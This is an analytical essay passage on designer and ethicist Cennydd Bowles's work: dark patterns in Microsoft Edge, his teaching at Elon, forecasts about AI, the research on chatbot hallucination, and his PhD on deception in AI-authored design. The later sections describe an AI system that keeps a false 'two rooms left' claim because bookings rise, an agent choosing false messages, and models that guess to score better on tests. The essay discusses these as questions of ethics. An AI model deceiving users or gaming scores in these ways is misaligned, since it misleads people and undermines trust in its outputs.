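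The study is weaker on effects. Brignull and Bowles suspected that the patterns had helped Edge to grow, but accepted that they could not separate the patterns' effect from that of Microsoft's marketing. Between early 2024 and early 2026, Edge's share of browsing on Windows rose by 3.9 percentage points worldwide. It rose by 6.6 points in Germany, where Brignull and Bowles found fewer harmful patterns, and by only 4.3 in the United States. These figures don't support the suspicion, though they don't show that the patterns were harmless either. Watching a few dozen people try to install Firefox, as Bowles had recommended in his first book, would have shown how many gave up and at which screen.

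### The RSPCA and the business case

In late 2024 Bowles began working with the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. He reviewed a new AI-driven project for ethical risks and opportunities, helped define what the charity would need for its later technology work, and trained staff just before Christmas. In the training he asked them to discuss which issues mattered most in their own setting. He hoped to leave a working group that could continue after he finished in February 2025.

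He liked the job partly because he cared about the cause, and partly because the staff were committed and understood that good intentions "don't scale" without policies and processes. This view gives institutions a larger role than his A List Apart columns did, where he relied on individual courage. He did not say what the AI project was or what his review changed in it, so the example illustrates his method without showing how well it worked.

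Early in 2025 Bowles was also helping a client persuade its senior managers to support responsible technology, the practice of finding and reducing a product's harms both during and after its development. He sent the client arguments about lower risk, new revenue and reduced costs, but thought the caveats he attached were the most important part. Bowles wrote that someone who relies entirely on financial arguments for ethics implies that moral behaviour is worthwhile only because it earns money. That person then has no grounds, he argued, to object when somebody proposes something horrifying that would earn far more.

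For example, suppose a subscription company agrees to make cancelling easier because it would save £200,000 a year in complaints and refunds. A year later, a product manager calculates that hiding the cancel button would bring in £2 million. If the saving was the only reason anyone gave for the policy, the company now has a financial reason ten times as large to reverse it.

This is a good argument, but it applies only when money is the only reason given. A doctor who tells a patient that giving up smoking will save her £3,000 a year isn't implying that her health doesn't matter. Similarly, an ethicist can show a finance director the savings without agreeing that savings should decide the question. The danger is mainly practical, because people tend to remember the reason they were given when they approved something and will return to it when they reconsider.

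Bowles advised clients to keep the financial arguments and add others. They could appeal to the organisation's mission, to the duty many staff feel to treat users well, or to integrity, since someone who behaves by one standard at home and another at work compromises part of herself. He had found that senior specialists who don't manage people often preferred these reasons. Many middle and senior managers thought them naive, though top executives objected less often. "So be it," he wrote of the people who resisted. The added arguments seem to work best on people who need the least persuading, and accepting the managers' resistance is a serious concession because they usually set the budgets and deadlines.

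Bowles had made commercial arguments himself at the ICO. In *Announcing 'Privacy, Seriously'*, he promoted an event for designers by claiming that privacy could become "a powerful differentiator". In the guidance he worked on, the ICO's *The case for privacy* starts with the legal requirement and also covers people's rights and the time and money an organisation can save. The law is useful because it gives a manager a reason to protect privacy that doesn't depend on profit or conscience, although a cynical company can treat a fine as one more cost.

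The sensible course is probably to use the financial case to start the work, and then have the organisation write down what it will refuse to do, before anyone makes the £2 million proposal.

### Teaching

While advising others, Bowles began a master's in practical ethics at Oxford in 2021, expecting to graduate in 2024. The university listed robot rights among his research interests. By 2022 he was also a visiting lecturer at the Royal College of Art and Manchester Metropolitan University, according to AIGA, the American design association.

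His longest teaching job was at Elon University in North Carolina, where he spent the first half of 2024 on a Fulbright award, part of a US government exchange programme. Pembroke College, Oxford, said in *Pembroke Student Receives a Fulbright Award to the US* that he would study how technology teams can foresee and reduce the harms of what they make, drawing on futures thinking, safety engineering and moral philosophy. The research was to be the basis for a book, *What Could Go Wrong?* He also had to write a course almost from scratch, which left him with 40 hours of tested material but less time for research.

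Bowles described the course, Ethics in Interactive Media, in *American impressions*. It began with cases such as the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision, then connected them to the three ethical theories from *Future Ethics*. Students spent a week each on persuasive technology, privacy and digital wellbeing, moved on to the short-term and long-term ethics of AI, and ended with practical ways to anticipate harm. They had three hours and 20 minutes of class a week and five hours of reading or assessed work.

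The first three assignments were 1,000-word essays on whether it is ever acceptable to knowingly release a biased algorithm, whether apps should use "streaks" to encourage habits, and whether people's consent to the use of their data is valid when the technology is so complex.

For the fourth assignment, Bowles played a product lead at Meta, and the students acted as its ethics committee. He proposed "Facebook Dating 2.0", an imaginary feature that would use AI to infer who was romantically interested in whom. He wrote the proposal in the language of a big technology company and planted some obvious problems in it. A student might point out, for instance, that the feature could reveal a gay user's attraction to people who would hurt him for it. In the final project, worth 40% of the grade, each student criticised a real app and recommended improvements while Bowles raised the objections a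 manager would, such as why the company should bother when a competitor doesn't.

These were good exercises, because spotting a problem is often easier than defending the solution to someone who wants to launch. Bowles thought the committee went very well and that students built on each other's points. He also had success with video feedback, hiding the grade partway through so that students would watch. Letting students revise their first two essays worked well too. One student's grade rose from 2 to 9 out of 10 in six weeks.

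Other parts of the course failed. Students did less of the reading as the term went on, and Bowles concluded that he should have tied the essay questions more closely to it. He had asked them to bring in news stories that raised ethical questions, but most didn't follow the news. The participation marks mostly padded their grades. The class was also narrow, made up mostly of postgraduates in design or content strategy, with only one man and nobody from computer science. Ethics electives tend to attract people who already care about ethics, and this one missed many of the future engineers who will build the systems it covered.

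Bowles first wanted to ban generative AI entirely, because he thought it could not yet do the reasoning that moral philosophy requires. After a discussion with the class, he let students use it for one final pass to tidy a nearly finished draft. He was sure some of the weaker students used it for more than that, but he thought detection was unworkable and admitted he was "no closer to an answer". His reason for a ban depended on how good the models were in 2024. A more durable reason is that students learn to argue by constructing arguments themselves, and a model that reasons well makes it more tempting to skip the practice. Assessments like the committee and the final presentation are also less vulnerable to AI misuse than essays, because students have to answer objections on the spot.

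He admitted that his dislike of utilitarianism shows in his teaching too. When he asks audiences which ethical theory they find most convincing, they tend not to choose it, and he said he would work on that. This doesn't prove that he influenced them, because many people dislike the theory anyway. But his dislike matters in a course like this one, because his first essay question, on releasing a biased algorithm, partly concerns whether the benefits to some people can outweigh the harm to others. Utilitarianism offers the most direct method for answering that, so a student who found it convincing had to argue for it to a tough marker who did not.

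## Views on AI and departure from the industry, 2024–2026

People at Elon wanted to know what Bowles thought of AI, including whether it could help them and whether it was an existential threat to humanity. In his account of the visit, posted in July 2024, he wrote that he was surprised to find himself "prevaricating". He suggested some risks to watch for and described the view from a country less hostile to regulation, but he didn't answer the larger question.

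He gave two reasons. Expertise had made him distrust simple answers, and he thought nobody likes an opinionated outsider who leaves before the consequences arrive. The first reason is fair, although someone who won't answer yes or no can still say whether the danger seems closer to one in ten or one in a million. The second is considerate but has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

His other blog posts from 2024 and 2025 contain nothing about human extinction, people losing control of AI systems, or alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend. He had earlier warned that advanced AI without moral guardrails could be profoundly dangerous, so he evidently doesn't dismiss the subject. But in those posts he sides neither with the people who campaign on extinction risk nor with those who call it a distraction from present harms.

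### Automated product development

Bowles was much more willing to discuss how AI would affect products and the people who make them. In spring 2024 he gave a talk at the University of Washington called *What Could Go Wrong?* In *New talk*, he described one of its themes as the "false dichotomy" between regulation and the ethics of practitioners. A regulator can ban fake countdown timers, for instance, but someone inside a company has to notice that its new chatbot is inventing discounts, probably long before the regulator hears of it. That employee will find it easier to stop the launch if the law supports her.

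He also discussed red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its faults, and criticised lean and agile development, in which teams release early and improve the product in short cycles. Teams that plan only two weeks ahead have no obvious point at which to consider how their product will affect people in the long term. His views had changed since 2013, when he told readers of A List Apart that experienced designers could often skip the research and improve their work in stages.

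That July, Larry Swanson interviewed him for the podcast Content + AI. Bowles predicted that AI would fairly soon allow companies to automate product development almost completely, leaving people to orchestrate the work. He expected "rapidly iterating mediocrity rather than considered excellence", and was pessimistic about people's long-term prospects in an AI economy. He was right about the direction, since AI agents now write a good deal of software. His prediction of mediocrity is harder to check. An automated system that tries hundreds of designs will find the one that scores best, so the quality of the result depends heavily on whether the score measures something worthwhile.

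Bowles had been studying A/B testing, the usual way to measure a design's performance. A company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that performs better. By May 2025 he had defended his criticisms of the practice on Reid Blackman's podcast *Ethical Machines*, and he gave two of them in NowNext's *Figure and ground* (2025), an issue of his newsletter. He argued that the "datafied mindset" behind testing rests on verificationism, the largely abandoned theory that a factual statement has meaning only if observation could confirm it. He also argued that people who look only at numbers can miss evidence that they are hurting someone.

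The second criticism is much stronger. A manager can run A/B tests without any theory of meaning, simply because bookings are easier to count than resentment. But suppose a betting app tests a brighter "deposit again" button and deposits rise by 4%. The dashboard shows a success, while the support inbox contains an email from a man who has lost his rent money. The company could count such emails too, but only after someone decided that they mattered.

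### AI maximalism

By early 2025 Bowles thought politicians had come to share the industry's enthusiasm for AI. In *On AI maximalism*, he wrote that the British and American governments now hailed AI as an economic saviour and a national security necessity. He considered most of this posturing and responded with what he called "equally rushed, speculative reactions", several of which were specific enough to compare with events.

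Bowles said nobody serious in technology, venture capitalists aside, expected AI to double productivity in five years, but the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did. Doubling in five years would take growth of about 15% a year, and British output per hour has grown by well under 1% a year on average since the 2008 financial crisis. Bowles was right not to believe this. But when the government launched its AI plan in January 2025, it cited a much smaller number, an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI might raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Over five years that comes to about 8%, which is still optimistic.

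Bowles expected the FTSE and the NASDAQ to rise because he believed they measure economic activity. They actually track share prices, which depend on what investors expect companies to earn. Both rose by about a fifth in 2025, but banks, miners and defence companies accounted for much of the FTSE's rise, so it is poor evidence of an AI boom.

Bowles thought AI's threat to jobs was "real and looming" and that no government was anywhere near ready for it, but he gave no date or number. British unemployment rose from about 4.5% to just over 5% during 2025, as he might have expected, but employers also began paying higher National Insurance contributions that April, and any effect of AI would have to be separated from the effect of that increase. In his own field, he predicted that machine-learning engineers and data scientists would become more valuable and that UX designers and researchers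 would not.

He also expected efforts to anticipate harm to "fall from fashion". He thought governments' enthusiasm would give bad companies an excuse to drop ethics work as "woke obstruction", just as they were dropping diversity programmes. He found some consolation in thinking that the same companies would need people like him to clean up the resulting harms. He expected good companies to continue their responsible AI programmes, and expected to work with those companies more.

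Eighteen months later, in *Radius collapse*, a NowNext newsletter from September 2026, he wrote that the flourishing responsible technology scene of a few years earlier seemed "terribly distant". He had found a few decent projects, including the second Microsoft study and ethics training for GDS, the British government's digital service, but he was tired of chasing work. His experience so far matched the gloomy half of his forecast but not the consoling half. One freelancer's experience is weak evidence about an industry, and the GDS work complicates his argument, because part of the government he had called credulous was paying for ethics training.

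Bowles thought most of the public feared AI and that pursuing it despite their fear was "the politics of paternalism". He expected mass protests unless people soon saw AI greatly improve their lives outside work, and thought these protests could bring alternative parties to power, probably from the far right.

This depends on whether fear of AI decides how people vote. Someone can worry about AI, use it every day, and still care more about rent when they vote. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, led British polls for much of 2025 with a campaign centred on immigration, so an election win for the party wouldn't prove Bowles right about the reason. It would be better evidence if people who had lost work to AI switched parties more often than similar people who had not.

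These forecasts would be easier to judge if Bowles had attached dates and probabilities. *Futures Studies and IS* (Bowles, Niederman and Van Slyke, 2026) set a higher standard. It was an editorial for a special issue of a journal of information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. The three argued that good futures work is "no mere speculation" and draws on empirical evidence, and that information systems research has room for more imagination. They acknowledged that a discipline built on evidence might seem a poor match for one concerned with things that haven't happened. They wanted researchers to look further ahead and cope better with change. Bowles's post on maximalism makes readers look ahead, but it offers little evidence for his predicted chain from job losses to protest to a change of government.

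### Why chatbots make things up

In another post from early 2025, *Hallucinations and fabrication*, Bowles returned to his dislike of the word "hallucinate", which made him think of a confused emeritus professor. He accepted that fabrication was partly a by-product of how the systems work, since they produce probable text from data of uneven quality and may fill a gap with something that looks right. But he repeated his charge that companies put plausibility first, and now suggested they do so because an impressive product gets people talking, brings in investment and raises the share price. He wrote that the systems could instead "be programmed to be honest about their limitations".

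That September, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave an explanation that partly supports him. Models first learn from large amounts of text, and some facts in it follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once, for example, a model can't work it out from other birthdays, so it will tend to get such facts wrong even if everything it read was true. Developers then judge the model with tests that usually give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

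Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions on a 100-question test and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, its expected score is 73, but it gives 27 wrong answers on average. If each wrong answer lost a point, the expected score from guessing would fall to 46. Kalai and colleagues wanted the field to change the scoring of its most influential existing tests, because adding another test for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

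Three of those four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they were less critical of the companies than Bowles was. They described a bad incentive across the field, rather than the choice by companies that Bowles described. The two accounts are compatible, because companies decide which scores to pursue and advertise. But the accounts suggest different remedies. A company that trains its model to express uncertainty may rank lower on leaderboards, however good its values, and a change in scoring would remove that penalty for everyone.

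Some of the demand for plausibility comes from the ordinary people who rate models' answers, as well as from investors. Developers use these ratings to refine their models, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The models are therefore trained to produce confident-sounding answers, though the company still decides what to ask its raters to reward.

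It is less clear how easily developers could make the systems honest. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though this doesn't excuse a model that never admits doubt. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that when they are 70% confident, they are right about 70% of the time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, describes models as systematically overconfident. "Programmed" therefore makes the job sound simpler than it is.

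Bowles had less support for his claim that, as far as anyone knew, companies made no substantial effort to sift their sources for credibility. OpenAI had explained in 2020 that it filtered the web pages used to train GPT-3 by their resemblance to better-quality text, and gave extra weight to Wikipedia. Neither step checks whether a page is true. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI search summaries presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

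Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also objected to talk of hallucination, calling it "misleading and potentially damaging", and preferred "bullshitting". Bowles's word, "fabrication", can imply deliberate deception. A scientist who fabricates data knows that she has no such data, whereas presumably nobody involved in Google's summary wanted the public to believe in the bees. Bowles meant the word as a criticism of companies, but he also wrote that "AIs are fabricating information", which makes it sound as if the machine intends to deceive.

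### Leaving the industry

Bowles explained his departure in November 2025 in an online conversation for the UX community run by Rosenfeld Media. In his summary of *Exit Interview #2* (2025), he wrote that he was leaving after two decades "not out of burnout, but disillusionment". He thought design had once tried to improve people's experience but now too often served "the false gods of metrics and efficiency", and that the industry was embracing methods that would turn its own work into a commodity. He hoped his study of deception and morality in AI might help return design to its original purpose. On his blog, he added that the "wretched desperation" of LinkedIn had been central to his decision.

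Early in 2025 Bowles was due to tell a conference in Brighton that designers and researchers could either give in and take the pay cheque or "raise a new flag" for technology that was compassionate as well as profitable. By May he had written that he had ditched "a perfectly good career", and he had started planning a PhD.

He was also working on a book of short essays for practitioners, on questions such as how to convince management and whether ethics is futile under capitalism, but he later abandoned it. He told his newsletter's readers that it would have been "competent and useful" but also "anodyne", and that he no longer felt he owed the industry anything. AI had put him off writing altogether for many months, because he wondered what the point was if machines did it better and used people's work as raw material. He recovered his interest through the philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark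 that she wanted to understand things, not to be influential.

By then he was describing himself as "burned out chasing work", although he had earlier denied being burned out. He lost faith in the industry during the same years that demand for his services fell, and he may not know himself how much each contributed to his leaving. His departure is therefore limited evidence about whether people can still reform technology companies from within, especially since he was a consultant short of clients rather than an employee whose managers kept overruling him.

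### Deception without intent

In September 2026 Bowles was about to begin a full-time PhD in philosophy at the University of Leeds, in its IDEA Centre for applied ethics, with co-supervisors from the university's design school. His research question was whether deception and manipulation are "morally permissible in AI-authored design", which he said needed a fuller answer than "obviously not".

One reason is that some deception in design seems harmless. In some lifts, the button for closing the doors does nothing. A passenger who presses it wrongly believes she is hurrying the doors, but she waits the same few seconds, perhaps a little less impatiently, and would probably laugh if she found out. At the other extreme, a hotel website might claim that only two rooms are left when there are 40. The visitor books in a hurry, pays more than she needed to, and would be angry to find out. Both designs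 give someone a false belief, but the hotel exploits it at the visitor's expense.

Many cases fall in between. A budgeting app might understate its owner's bank balance by £50 to stop her overspending. She may well benefit, and a utilitarian could approve. A Kantian would object that the app is managing her instead of informing her, and would probably have doubts about the lift button too.

Bowles had already worked on voice cloning, which raises similar questions. He co-wrote a paper on cloning familiar voices with a group led by Carolyn McGettigan, a speech scientist at University College London, and the *Journal of the British Academy* published it in September 2025. Some systems can now copy a voice from a few seconds of recording. The group set fraud aside and concentrated on intentional, lawful uses, such as a parent lending their voice to a bedtime audiobook. The preprint, *Voice cloning*,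 combines psychological research on how people hear their own and others' voices with insights from speech therapy, ethics and law.

Meneses summarised the ethical discussion in *When a Voice Is No Longer a Person*. The law treats a recording of someone's voice as personal data, but it is unclear whether that person owns a clone of it, and protection after death is patchy. Biased training data can also mean worse results for people with less common accents. The group looked ahead to "digital afterlives", in which software imitates the dead. These might comfort a grieving family, but they raise questions about whether the dead person agreed and how such conversations affect the living.

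McGettigan and her co-authors also considered listeners, who may trust a machine too much when it sounds human, especially if they know the voice. So listeners can be misled even when the speaker has given permission. For instance, a mother can agree to the bedtime audiobook while her son believes she recorded it for him.

In all these examples, a person decided what somebody else would hear or see, but AI-authored design may involve no such person. Suppose the hotel company asks an AI system to increase bookings. The system writes 500 versions of the page, tests them on visitors and keeps the most successful, which includes the false claim about two rooms. No employee wrote the claim or asked for it, and the system may have kept it only because bookings went up. Philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. By that definition, perhaps nobody deceived the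 visitor, even though she lost as much money as she would have if a dishonest manager had written the claim.

One solution is to define deception without mentioning intent. In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth. This definition includes the hotel page and sensibly excludes a receptionist who once misreads 40 as 2. Brignull and Bowles had also left intent out of their definition when they assessed Microsoft's designs.

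The hotel manager who asked for more bookings, without requiring the page to match the room database, was at least careless. As Bowles wrote in *Future Ethics*, unintended does not mean unforeseeable. If the manager discovers the false claim and leaves it up because it is profitable, she now intends the deception, whoever wrote it. Some AI systems may also come closer to having intentions of their own, such as an agent that predicts what a visitor will believe and chooses a false message for that reason, rather than simply keeping whichever page scored best.

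The harmless cases may be harder to judge. A human designer can defend the lift button by saying she wanted to make the wait less frustrating. A system that kept the button because complaints fell had no such motive. If motives help to make a deception permissible, the same button could be acceptable when a person designs it and wrong when a machine does, even though the passenger's experience is the same.
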